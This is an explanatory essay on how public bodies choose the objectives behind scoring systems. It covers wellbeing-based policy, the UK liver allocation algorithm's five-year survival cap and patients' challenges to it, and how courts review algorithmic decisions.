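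How harmful unemployment appears can depend on the theory of wellbeing used. HM Treasury cites a British estimate that people without work score 0.46 points lower on life satisfaction, after allowing for their lost income. But Frijters and colleagues report that adding up people's moods over the previous day can imply that unemployment does not make them unhappy. They consider this result so unlikely that it counts against the method. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure could instead conclude that satisfaction surveys exaggerate the harm of unemployment. A larger survey would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether to count satisfaction or mood.

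The capability approach supports a different complaint. People get used to many changes in their lives, and the effect on their satisfaction often fades. Suppose Marta can no longer leave her flat, and over two years her answer rises again from 3 to 5. The city's records would show an improvement although she can do no more than before. On a capability view, the city should ask whether she can get out. Supporters of satisfaction measures reply that somebody has to decide what goes on a list of capabilities and how much each one counts, whereas Marta can weigh things for herself when she answers a question about her life as a whole. Frijters and colleagues value life satisfaction partly because it puts individuals "at the top of the judgement tree". This is an advantage over an index that officials put together, but the city still decides what to do with Marta's answer.

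People who accept satisfaction as the goal can still object to the survey. The objection that a number from 0 to 10 means nothing is weak, because friends and interviewers tend to agree with people's own ratings, and low scores help to predict who will leave a job, separate from a spouse or die sooner. Other criticisms are stronger. Answers depend partly on which questions come earlier and on whether the interview takes place by telephone or face to face. They also vary a good deal from one occasion to the next, so researchers need large samples to measure an effect precisely. A national programme can average over thousands of people, but Marta's place in the ranking could depend heavily on one answer she gave on one afternoon. Once applicants learn that their answers affect who gets support, they also have a reason to answer strategically.

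Wellbeing data leave some people out. The national survey behind Britain's wellbeing figures samples more than 300,000 adults a year but excludes care homes and prisons, so Marta could no longer be sampled if she moved into a care home. For small children and people with severe Alzheimer's disease, Frijters and colleagues suggest using a carer's rating of the person's satisfaction, and say that this choice, too, should be open to challenge.

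### Adding up people and years

A citizen who accepts the theory and the survey could still dispute how the city adds up the scores. Suppose the city can fund only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A would raise 1,000 people's scores from 7.0 to 7.3 for a year, a total of 300 points. Programme B would raise 100 people's scores from 3.0 to 5.5, a total of 250 points. If the city simply adds the points, it picks A. If it counts every point gained below 5 twice, B's total rises to 450, because each participant gains two points below 5 and half a point above it. The city then picks B, although the survey answers and predicted effects are the same.

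| How the city adds up | Programme A | Programme B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point counts equally, over one year | 300 points | 250 points | A |
| Points gained below 5 count double, over one year | 300 points | 450 points | B |
| Every point counts equally, over two years, if half of B's gain lasts and none of A's does | 300 points | 375 points | B |
| Only people who rise from below 5 to above it count | 0 people | 100 people | B |

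B would win with any weight above 1.25 on points gained below 5, not only with a weight of two. A council that uses a plain sum is also choosing a weight of 1, and a resident can ask it to defend that number like any other.

Two residents might both ask for double weight for different reasons. One might think that moving from 3 to 4 on the scale improves someone's life more than moving from 7 to 8. The Treasury's guidance assumes that the two steps are equal and that a point means the same for everyone. Whether that is right is partly a factual matter, although Frijters and colleagues concede that the evidence on equal steps is limited. The other resident might accept that the steps are equal but believe that people who are badly off have a stronger claim to help. Research on the scale could not settle whether she is right. Marta's complaint that half a point means more to someone at 3 than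 to someone at 6 could rest on either view, and the council would have to ask her which.

The Treasury allows officials to give extra weight to some people's gains, but the weights depend on income. The formula divides the median income of the whole population by the median income of the group that benefits, after adjusting for household size, and raises the result to the power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. If the participants in both programmes have the national median income, every weight is 1 and programme A still ranks higher. In one example in the 2021 guidance, a youth programme helps people into work. The guidance multiplies their extra income by 2.4 because they are poor, but counts their extra life satisfaction at the usual monetary value.

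Frijters and colleagues regard income as a poor guide to who is miserable. Treating mental illness, for instance, would mainly help people with low satisfaction, but a table that sorted people by income would hide this. They would show the results separately for people at different levels of happiness. They give no figure for how much extra weight the miserable should get and suggest asking the population. That would give citizens a say in choosing the objective, though a majority with scores of 7 or 8 might not favour people like Marta.

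The third row of the table concerns time. Marta's city stops counting after twelve months, so it would ignore any benefit after that. With a longer horizon, it would still have to decide how much a later gain is worth now. Under the 2021 guidance, a WELLBY loses 1.5 per cent of its value for each year of delay over the first 30 years, so 100 points gained 30 years from now count as 64 today. Frijters and colleagues break this rate into 1 per cent for the risk that some catastrophe will wipe out the benefit and 0.5 per cent for how much less the present generation cares about future ones. Evidence about risk can inform the 1 per cent, but the 0.5 per cent is a moral judgement, and without it the 100 points would count as 74.

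A harder dispute arises when a policy makes lives longer. One common approach multiplies the extra years by how far the person's satisfaction during them exceeds the score that is as bad as death. If that score is 1, ten more years for someone at 8 are worth 70 points, and ten more years for someone at 3 are worth 20. Maximising the total would mean saving the more satisfied person first, which many people would reject even if they accepted WELLBYs for decisions about parks and bus routes. Health services that allocate organs must similarly decide whether to consider the quality of the years gained as well as their number.

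### What the total may not override

Some objections to a wellbeing objective call for a limit on it. Suppose the city could make 5,000 residents 0.1 points more satisfied by moving a hostel for 50 homeless people to an industrial estate, which would make each of the 50 two points less satisfied. The residents would gain 500 points in total and the people in the hostel would lose 100. Giving losses more than five times the weight of gains would stop the move, but in a somewhat larger neighbourhood the gains would again exceed the weighted losses. Someone who thinks the 50 have a right to remain in the city wants a limit that applies however many neighbours would gain.

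British guidance allows for such limits. HM Treasury tells officials not to choose a proposal based on a single total, and reminds them that public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality. In Wales, a law on the wellbeing of future generations also places duties on public bodies. A citizen may also care about how the city reaches its decision. The 2021 guidance cites research in which people sometimes preferred a worse outcome if they thought the process was fair. An economist could count a fair process as another source of satisfaction in the total. Marta might answer that she is entitled to a hearing even if it doesn't make her more satisfied.

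### Should a government maximise wellbeing at all?

Frijters and colleagues, who include Richard Layard, one of the best-known advocates of happiness as a public goal, would go much further than current British practice. They would have governments rank all possible policies by the extra happiness each one produces per pound and fund them from the top until the money runs out. A policy passes if:

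extra happiness ÷ net cost > λ

Here λ is the ratio achieved by the last policy the budget can cover. It works like the threshold in Marta's city, but applies to policies instead of applicants.

The main argument for this rule is that governments have to compare unlike things anyway. A ministry choosing between a bypass and a mental health clinic needs a common standard, and *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) argues that the population's wellbeing is the most reasonable one. Money is a poor alternative because a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Supporters also expect the change to shift priorities. In the British data that Frijters and colleagues present, a handful of social and economic factors explain 19 per cent of the differences in adults' life satisfaction. Income accounts for only about a tenth of that 19 per cent, while relationships, work and health,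 especially mental health, account for most of the rest. Supporters respond to the worry that the measure is crude by saying that health economists began with crude measures of healthy life decades ago and improved them through use and criticism.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have long opposed governments trying to maximise national happiness. Stutzer's *Happiness and public policy* (2019) discusses the subject from "a procedural perspective". Frey and Stutzer argue that a government judged by a happiness figure will be tempted to manipulate it, and that citizens who know how the figure will be used may misreport how they feel. They also object that maximisation reduces citizens to suppliers of data, although people value having a say in decisions as well as the results. They would use happiness research to inform public debate and compare institutions, and leave the choice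 of goals to democratic politics.

Frijters and colleagues accept part of this. They list lying and slanted questionnaires among the drawbacks of life satisfaction, and they want elected politicians to go on setting the total budget. A defender could add that governments are also tempted to manipulate unemployment figures, and the usual remedy is an independent statistics office. This is a fair answer on manipulation, but it does not give citizens a say in the goal. In a footnote, Frijters and colleagues write that people should broadly agree that their government exists for their combined wellbeing, and that policies should then be judged by their effects on whatever measure is in use. Marta might agree with the general idea and still want a say in how the city combines her wellbeing with Henrik's.

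Singh and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova make a similar objection to happiness economics. They call it technocratic because it treats questions about how people should live as technical problems for experts, when citizens ought to argue them out politically. *Happiness and Public Spending*, in a journal of free-market economics, goes further and describes happiness policy as social engineering that hands government to pollsters. Frijters and colleagues would answer that their experts only collect people's own judgements of their lives. But people who judge their own lives are not thereby endorsing a plain sum or a one-year horizon, and the two programmes show that such choices can decide who gets help.

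As a remedy, Alexandrova and the social scientist Mark Fabian propose developing measures together with the people measured. They reason that calling something "wellbeing" makes a value judgement as well as describing it, so expertise alone cannot define it. They have done this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship. In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) also argue for moving beyond the perspective of the social planner, an imagined official who weighs everyone's welfare from above. In Marta's city, applicants and carers might replace the single question with several, about getting out of the house, choosing when to eat and seeing people they like.

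This approach makes programmes harder to compare. The Treasury recommends standard, tested questions because they let officials compare one programme with another. A council cannot easily use a measure that older residents design for home support to decide whether to spend the money on young offenders instead. Comparability matters less for a single scheme like Marta's, and the case for involving applicants is strong. But Marta and Henrik could write the questionnaire together and still disagree about whose gains should count for more.

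### "This is for your own good"

Suppose the city plans to replace weekly visits to Marta's neighbours with a daily call from a computer. If it says the change will save £400,000, they can answer that the city gains and they lose. If it says the calls make people more satisfied with their lives, it is harder for them to object, because a woman who would rather have a visitor now seems to be mistaken about her own interests. Companies can use the same justification. In 2018, Facebook presented changes to its news feed as good for users' wellbeing.

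Research partly supports the city. HM Treasury notes that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, and it advises officials to consider satisfaction data where such mistakes are common. In one of its examples, a survey of what households would pay to avoid sewage flooding inside the home implied a value of £101,500 per property, while the WELLBY method, which uses satisfaction data, gave £145,220. The Treasury suggests that part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about reducing a hypothetical risk, while the satisfaction data came from people who had been flooded.

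A person can reject what would make her happier without making a mistake. Frijters and colleagues describe a survey that asked people to choose between pairs of options, such as more sleep or more income, and to say which would give them a happier life. Most people chose the option they expected to make them happier, but some did not, and their sense of purpose and control over their lives also helped to explain the choices. The neighbours may prefer a visitor because they value human company for its own sake, and a finding about average satisfaction would not show that they are wrong.

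A wellbeing objective also lets citizens use their own experience as evidence against the city. If recipients of the calls report lower satisfaction a year later, the city has failed by its own standard, whereas under a savings target their unhappiness would be irrelevant. Bennett School (2021), in a post on wellbeing policy, says that letting citizens decide what counts as "better" for them limits both paternalism and rule by experts. If citizens don't decide this, a wellbeing objective is probably easier to challenge than a cost-saving one on the grounds that its proxy fails, but harder to challenge as an aim, since few people want to argue against wellbeing.

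The phrase can also be untrue. The city estimated that a place would make Marta 0.4 points more satisfied, but refused her one because it expected other people to gain more, so the refusal was not for her own good. If the city's letter explained this, she could dispute the trade-off. A letter about its commitment to residents' wellbeing would leave her wondering what she had misunderstood.

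## How did patients challenge the objective of the UK's liver allocation algorithm?

Since 2018 the NHS has used an algorithm to rank most adults waiting for a liver transplant. It estimates how long each patient would live with the liver on offer and how long without it, and puts the patient with the largest difference first. Neither estimate counts survival beyond five years. Patients objected to that limit three years before the system started, and patient groups were still objecting in 2025.

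### What the score measures

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation across the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Until then, regions had distributed livers according to how ill their patients were, using a formula based on a few blood tests. The new scheme, which covers livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem tests, ranks patients nationally by Transplant Benefit Score. Emergency cases and a few other groups, including some children, come first. After them, the service offers the liver to the highest scorer whose blood group and weight suit the donor's. If that patient's surgeons decline, the next patient gets the offer.

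Many patients receive a liver without being selected by the score. One in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list goes to people with unusual complications, who are ranked by waiting time. When a donor has died because their heart stopped, the hospital that receives the liver chooses the patient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. The score determined who received 2,389 of those livers, though that count excludes the first Covid wave, when hospitals could give a liver to any urgent patient.

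The score itself is a subtraction:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Accounts of the score differ on what its two quantities measure. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, at one point describe them as chances of surviving for five years. The methods paper for the score's 2022 update, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, uses the ambiguous phrase "estimated five year survival", but its appendix refers to expected survival. Typical scores also run from several hundred to well over a thousand, which makes sense only if they are in days. A patient who would die after four years therefore gets credit for those four years, whereas a score based on the chance of reaching five years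 would treat that patient the same as someone who died in the first week.

One statistical model estimates survival on the waiting list, and another estimates survival after a transplant until the patient dies or the new liver fails. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, type of disease and blood results, and six about the donor.

The waiting-list model is harder to build because no patient lives both with and without the transplant, which is also why nobody could check Marta's score. In the past, the sickest patients tended to receive livers and so dropped out of the waiting-list records just when they were most likely to die. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. They also had little data on long waits, because few people are still waiting after two years. For the update, they replaced this limited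 data with a survival curve estimated partly from other registries.

### How a five-year limit reverses the order

Take two invented patients, Leah and Graham, who could both use the same liver.

| Expected years of life | Leah, 30 | Graham, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetime, without a transplant | 8 | 1.5 |
| Whole lifetime, with a transplant | 40 | 14 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **32** | **12.5** |
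| Next five years only, without a transplant | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Next five years only, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.6** | **3.0** |

Leah would gain far more life from the liver, but Graham would get it because his score is about 1,100 days and hers is 220. Her score can't rise much higher because she will probably be alive for most of the next five years even without a transplant, so a transplant can add little in that period. The other 31.4 years of her gain come later and don't count towards her score.

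Counting whole lifetimes would put Leah first, but there is still a good case for Graham. Suppose another suitable liver arrives in a year. If Graham gets the first one and Leah the second, both will probably live. If Leah gets the first, Graham may well die before the second arrives. Someone who wants as few people as possible to die waiting would treat Graham first, even though Leah stands to gain more years. The argument weakens as livers become scarcer, because Leah may then never get one.

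The scheme's designers had to serve both goals. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) reports that a working group began comparing methods in November 2013 to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended ranking by transplant benefit, which it expected to combine a patient's need with the good a particular liver would do. The two goals conflict for Leah and Graham, and a single score has to favour one of them.

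### The warning in 2015

In 2015, a patient group warned through official channels that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients." Its submission, which Narayanan and colleagues quote at length, explained that the score would count the gain over five years instead of the total gain, and that young adults would have to compete directly with older ones.

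The submission also argued that long waits do particular damage to younger people's careers and family lives, and that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". This was an argument for the NHS to consider something besides how long patients survive, and survival data can't show whether it should. Better data could answer the complaint about the cap, because that complaint is based on the NHS's own goal of the longest survival.

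The designers chose five years because they had good records for that period but not for longer ones. Narayanan and colleagues find it unclear why the warning had no effect, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how much the cap would disadvantage younger patients. As late as 2024, the developers listed the cap among the score's limitations in a paper without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

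Narayanan and colleagues call such cases "target-construct mismatch", one of the recurring flaws they identify in an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. The target is what a model predicts, and the construct is what its designers want to know. Here the designers wanted to know how much longer a transplant would let someone live, but the model predicts how much of that extra life falls within five years. The health care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same flaw. Narayanan and colleagues add that official descriptions of the liver score emphasize its inputs, although the choice of target often matters more for fairness.

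The cap had a second effect that was not foreseen in the 2015 submission. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver, counted over those five years, is about four and a half years. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this figure, which is almost the same for everybody, so it mainly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. The model of survival after a transplant is also poor at distinguishing between patients. Given two patients, the updated version correctly predicts which will do better about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In practice, the score was mostly another measure of need, although the NHS had presented it as an improvement on ranking by need alone.

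### A fault that the NHS did correct

The scheme disadvantaged people with liver cancer from the start, for a reason unrelated to its aim. About a fifth of the adults who joined the waiting list in the year before the scheme began had liver cancer, but patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score in its first three years, excluding the Covid suspension. Researchers found that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The NHS had built separate models for the two groups from separate data, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the records were younger or healthier in other ways. The mistake showed up only when someone ran the same hypothetical patient through both models.

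People could agree that this was wrong without changing their view of what liver allocation should achieve. The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the NHS set up a working group. Its statisticians added four more years of records and ran 14 simulations, mostly of different versions of the score, on the patients and donors of 2018–19. The scheme began using new estimates on 4 October 2022, nearly three years after the group began.

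Oddly, among patients without cancer, the update's new waiting-list model put the risk of death or serious deterioration for those in hospital at only 55 per cent of the risk for otherwise similar patients at home. The NHS switched off the hospital factor in May 2023.

The cap remained through all of this work, perhaps partly because of how the statisticians compared versions of the score. They counted deaths and removals from the list, offers to cancer patients, and total years of life, but they estimated the years after a transplant with the same model that stops at five. A version that deprived young patients of decades of life beyond that point would have looked no worse in the results. The statisticians could use this test to find errors in pursuing the target but not faults in the target itself, as with an appeal that judges a decision by the institution's own objective.

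### A patient with a calculator

The dispute reached the wider public in November 2023, when the Financial Times published an investigation. Narayanan and colleagues retell its central story, that of Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had several genetic conditions including cystic fibrosis. She found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She also learned that doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal against it.

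Meredith eventually found a web page, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculated the score. By entering a patient's details and changing the age, she discovered how much the score favoured older people. She needed neither the formula nor the NHS's permission to do this. Huang and Grote's proposal would give applicants something similar, but the calculator had no limit on questions, and she could see how it scored patients unlike her. She would have learned much less about the objective from an explanation of her own score.

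If her medical records were accurate, an ordinary appeal would probably not have helped her. The claim that nobody could override the score needs some qualification, because the allocation policy in force since October 2025 refers to "mechanisms" for exceptional cases, and hospitals could always choose a patient themselves when a donor's heart had stopped. But neither gave patients a right to question the ranking.

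The newspaper also quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said it was impossible for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. An NHS spokesperson rejected a version of this claim, saying that over the previous three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures show that young patients could get priority. They don't establish whether those patients had a fair chance, which also depends on how many were waiting, how ill they were, and how often equally ill older patients received a liver.

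### Same illness, different age

Harrison also co-wrote a more systematic comparison, published in May 2024. The researchers took the ages and blood results of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers used representative synthetic data for the score's other inputs, calculated scores, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

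| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease on the older UK formula | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill according to the earlier formula and those used in the United States and much of Europe, but the older patients' scores were almost twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while they were still too well to qualify for a transplant, whereas many younger patients could reach it only when their disease had become highly urgent. The American system and the main European one did not rank patients by age in this way.

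Almost the whole gap comes from the second row of the table, where the model predicts that younger patients would live about 600 days longer than older ones without a transplant. This difference may be real or a mistake. The earlier formulas ignore age, but a 65-year-old may be closer to death than a 35-year-old with identical blood results. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the score is right about which group would live longer. The Edinburgh study warns that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list records might make the predictions inaccurate. Both may be correct, since younger patients could live longer without a transplant, but by fewer than 600 days.

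The third row shows how the cap hides differences in life expectancy. After a successful transplant, a 35-year-old can expect to live much longer than a 65-year-old, but the score records a difference of only 26 days, in the older patient's favour. Better estimates of waiting-list deaths would not change this row. It would change only if the NHS counted more of the years after the transplant.

The researchers used modelled scores for patients from one unit, so their figures are strong evidence of how the score treats age but don't measure how many young people across Britain died or waited longer because of the ranking. The NHS could cite the same research to defend treating age this way. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients, death rates evened out across age groups, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Anyone who thinks patients should run the same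 risk of dying on the list, whatever their age, could regard this as a success.

The long-term record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant compares patients by the year in which they joined the list. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, and 12 to 14 per cent within two years. Under the scheme, the one-year figure varied between 6 and 12 per cent and the two-year figure between 9 and 14. The best years under the scheme were clearly better than any before it, and the worst were about the same. Covid struck during this period and may explain some of the variation. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved lives, but suspect that it did so by measuring need more accurately or by sharing livers nationally, which helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers. If they are right, the NHS could keep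 those benefits without the five-year calculation.

### What patients asked for in 2025

In March 2025 the NHS was reviewing the scheme, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. The review covered the scheme's overall goals as well as how well it was working, which gave patients their first clear chance to dispute those goals since the score came into use.

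Seven patient organisations replied together in April, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. A transplant is the only lifesaving treatment. The joint response collected 103 signatures in a week.

One of its demands repeated the 2015 warning that the five-year cap underestimates the benefit to younger people. The organisations wrote that, with more data now available, the NHS should consider giving more weight to the years beyond the cap. Here they accepted that livers should go where they add the most life, but objected to the proxy and asked the NHS to measure that benefit better.

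Their demand to include quality of life goes further, because it challenges the algorithm's aim. The score counts every day of life equally, regardless of its quality. The response included anonymous accounts from people who had received transplants. One had waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Another had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep or hold down a job. Some patients reported suicidal thoughts. A person in this condition who is unlikely to die soon gets a low score, and the score is correct, since a transplant would add few days to her next five years. But it would give her a life she could enjoy. The organisations admitted that comparing quality of life between people with different liver diseases is difficult. If the NHS met this demand, it would face the same questions about surveys, scales and weights that a wellbeing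 objective raises. Narayanan and colleagues point out that methods which adjust years of life for their quality can give disabled people lower priority. That danger is greatest when a score counts the quality of life *after* treatment. The patients asked the NHS to consider how bad life is while waiting, which would give higher priority to people who are worse off.

The organisations also asked the NHS to review how much weight the score gives to age. This could be a complaint about the proxy, if the objection is that age makes the predictions inaccurate, or about the aim, if the objection is that a patient's age should never count against her, even when the prediction is right. Trivedi reported that patients also found the bias unfair because younger people had often been born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people had more often damaged their livers by drinking.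 This is a claim about who deserves a liver, and it would still apply if the score measured lifetime gains perfectly.

Narayanan and colleagues think that these systems tend to sideline such claims. Days of life are easy to add up, but committees don't want to decide how many points a patient should lose for having drunk too much. Officials can agree on an ethical rule with little debate when it looks like a technical calculation. Narayanan and colleagues do not necessarily oppose maximising years of life, but they want that goal to be chosen democratically, and they consider consultation on a single scheme too narrow. They also credit the scheme's developers with care and good intentions, and note that putting the rule into a formula at least made it precise enough to argue about. Under the old system, a patient would have found it much harder to show that her age counted against her.

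The remaining demands were about how to dispute the score. The organisations wanted independent experts to check the calculation, the NHS to publish it in a form that patients could follow, and patients to help monitor the scheme. None of this would change anyone's place in the ranking, but Meredith could not see what there was to object to until she found a calculator that somebody else had built.

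### What the review recommended

PSC Support's *NLOS*, its second response, describes the recommendations the review committee had drafted by September 2025. The committee proposed a score based on need that would include quality-of-life measures and more clinical information than the older blood-test formula. It recommended that age no longer count as an "unadjusted variable", that patients and doctors have a tool for calculating scores, and that patients be able to appeal against their priority. The committee also wanted to refine the scheme's objectives and make the score easier to adjust when new evidence appeared.

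The committee's proposals would meet most of the patients' demands, but they would move away from transplant benefit as the basis of the ranking rather than repair the proxy for it. The 2015 submission and the joint response both asked the NHS to count more of the years that a transplant adds, whereas a score based on need doesn't have to count those years at all. In the Edinburgh comparison, where the two age groups were equally ill, a needs score that left out age would close most of the gap between them. Leah's 32 years to gain would not put her ahead of Graham, who would still come first if he were more seriously ill.

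A score that leaves out age will also sometimes pass over the person in greater danger, if older patients really do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results. Narayanan and colleagues dislike leaving it out because, they argue, removing a sensitive input from a model usually fails to make it fair and can make matters worse. They would rather collect better data, or limit how far recipients' ages may depart from what society considers right. The word "unadjusted" still allows the NHS to use age in combination with other information.

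PSC Support strongly backed the calculator and the appeals process. It regarded the calculator as necessary for appeals, since patients cannot sensibly appeal against a score they have never seen. The committee also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses, which would work alongside appeals. A patient whose blood results understate how ill she is could appeal for an exception. If she thought the standard points for her diagnosis were too low for everybody, she would need to raise that with the people who set them.

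The medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant make the decision, as British Liver Trust explained when the review began. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, the medical director, Derek Manas, announced that the committee had finished and that the work would move into implementation, but he gave no date for a new score (Manas, 2025). One of the two people he put in charge was Ian Rowe, a Leeds doctor who had served on the working group behind the 2022 update and co-written both the research that exposed the cancer flaw and the Edinburgh study. NHS Blood and Transplant has since changed its rules to give children higher priority for adult donor hearts from December 2026, after what *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) describes as pressure from doctors and families.

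Liver patients have some reason to worry about delay. PSC Support complained that the NHS had failed for more than five years to make earlier changes to the scheme that its own advisers had agreed. The charity asked the NHS to make those changes without waiting for the new score, and to give the redesign adequate resources, including suitable computer systems. Until the new scheme had proved fair, it also wanted hospitals to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors had used that freedom to help patients left waiting under the existing score.

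## Can a court review what an algorithm optimises for?

If the NHS adopts a new liver score and patients still object to what it measures, they could ask a court to intervene. Marta could do the same about her city's ranking. In Britain, people usually do this through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. A judge who finds the ranking unlawful can stop the city from using it on anyone, which the official who reviewed Marta's file had no power to do. But the judge will not decide whether the city chose the best goal.

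### How judicial review differs from an appeal

A tribunal that hears an appeal on the merits can make the decision again. It might disagree with the city about how much help Marta needs and give her a place. In judicial review, the judge asks narrower questions, such as whether the city had the power to refuse her, followed a fair procedure and gave reasoning that made sense. If the city failed on one of these points, the judge will usually cancel the refusal and tell the city to decide again. The city can then refuse her again, as long as it does so lawfully.

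Marta can also challenge the policy behind the refusal, and a ruling on the policy would affect all 600 applicants. Judges are cautious about such claims because the legislature gave the choice of policy to the city, and because a court hears from the parties, not from Henrik or the council's budget officer. In England and Wales, a claimant also needs the court's permission to bring the case and must normally apply within three months. Judicial review covers only public functions, so it cannot be used to challenge a private lender's scoring model, although a government that buys a company's software is accountable for how it uses it.

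### A right to be heard about a case, but not about a rule

American constitutional law similarly distinguishes between a decision about one person and a rule for everyone. Two disputes over property taxes in Denver established this distinction.

In the first case, *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the adjoining land. The owners could complain in writing, but the council fixed each owner's share without a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that this denied them due process of law, because each owner had a right to argue about the charge in person and, if necessary, to bring evidence.

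The second dispute began when state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. A company that owned land there complained that it had not had a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the court rejected the complaint. It reasoned that a government cannot feasibly hear everyone a general rule affects, and that people protect themselves against bad rules through their power over those who make them. The court distinguished the paving case because the city had charged only a few owners there, each on individual grounds.

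Under this distinction, Marta would have a strong claim to be heard about whether her daughter lives with her, but almost none about how the city weights a point of life satisfaction. The court's reasoning is less convincing in her case than in that of Denver's landowners. A 40 per cent rise affected every property owner in the city, and together they had enough votes to put pressure on officials at the next election. Several hundred frail people who need home support have much less influence over the council.

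Legislation usually requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it before it takes effect, even when the constitution does not require a hearing. Algorithms make it harder to separate general rules from individual decisions, because a formula is a general rule but produces a separate number for each person. A hearing about that number achieves little if nobody may question the formula.

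### How far each legal ground reaches

A claimant must base her objection on a ground the court recognises. The details differ between countries, but six grounds cover most disputes about public algorithms.

| Ground | What the judge examines | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power and purpose | Whether the law allows the system, and whether the body is using its power for the purpose the legislature intended | The aim, if the legislature laid down a different one |
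| Consultation | Whether the body told people what it proposed and considered their replies | The process |
| Reasons | Whether people learn enough about a decision to dispute it | The process |
| Rationality | Whether a reasonable authority could have made this choice | Occasionally the proxy or the time period |
| Equality | Whether the system puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, and whether the body checked | The process, the proxy and some trade-offs |
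| Privacy and proportionality | Whether the benefit justifies the intrusion | The method and the trade-off, seldom the aim |

Purpose is the only ground that regularly allows a judge to reject an aim. In 1994, campaigners challenged Britain's decision to spend £234 million of its aid budget on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The statute allowed ministers to give aid to promote a country's development or economy, or the welfare of its people. Officials had advised that the dam was a bad investment, and the High Court held that such an unsound project fell outside the statutory purpose. The judges compared the government's aim with Parliament's, without having to decide for themselves what aid is for. The government then paid for the dam from other public funds.

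Consultation can reveal a trade-off without changing it. When central government cut its funding for council tax relief, the London borough of Haringey asked residents about a plan to pass the cut on to people who received the relief. It did not explain that it could have raised council tax, reduced services or used its reserves instead. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court found the consultation unlawful because residents needed to know about the alternatives. But the court did not order the council to consult again, so the scheme stayed in place.

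It is hard to show that a government decision is irrational, but claimants did so in a case about Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Software calculates the benefit from a person's earnings in each monthly period. Some people who were paid around the end of the month had two paydays in one period and none in the next, so the system treated them as if their income had doubled and then vanished. This cost four working mothers several hundred pounds a year. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to fix the problem was irrational, and ministers changed the regulations later that year. The court had corrected a proxy, earnings received within a fixed month, that poorly measured what these women earned each month. The government could not defend the mismatch by pointing to the aim of the benefit.

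Equality law could be more useful against a faulty proxy, because a claimant can point to the group it disadvantages. If a British public body ranked patients by predicted cost, as the American health care algorithm did, it would have to justify the effect on Black patients. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken their duty to consider equality by using facial recognition without doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, or object to the aim of finding wanted people.

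### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her own judgement to recommend a number of hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into 23 groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire, and each group had a set number of hours. The new system cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

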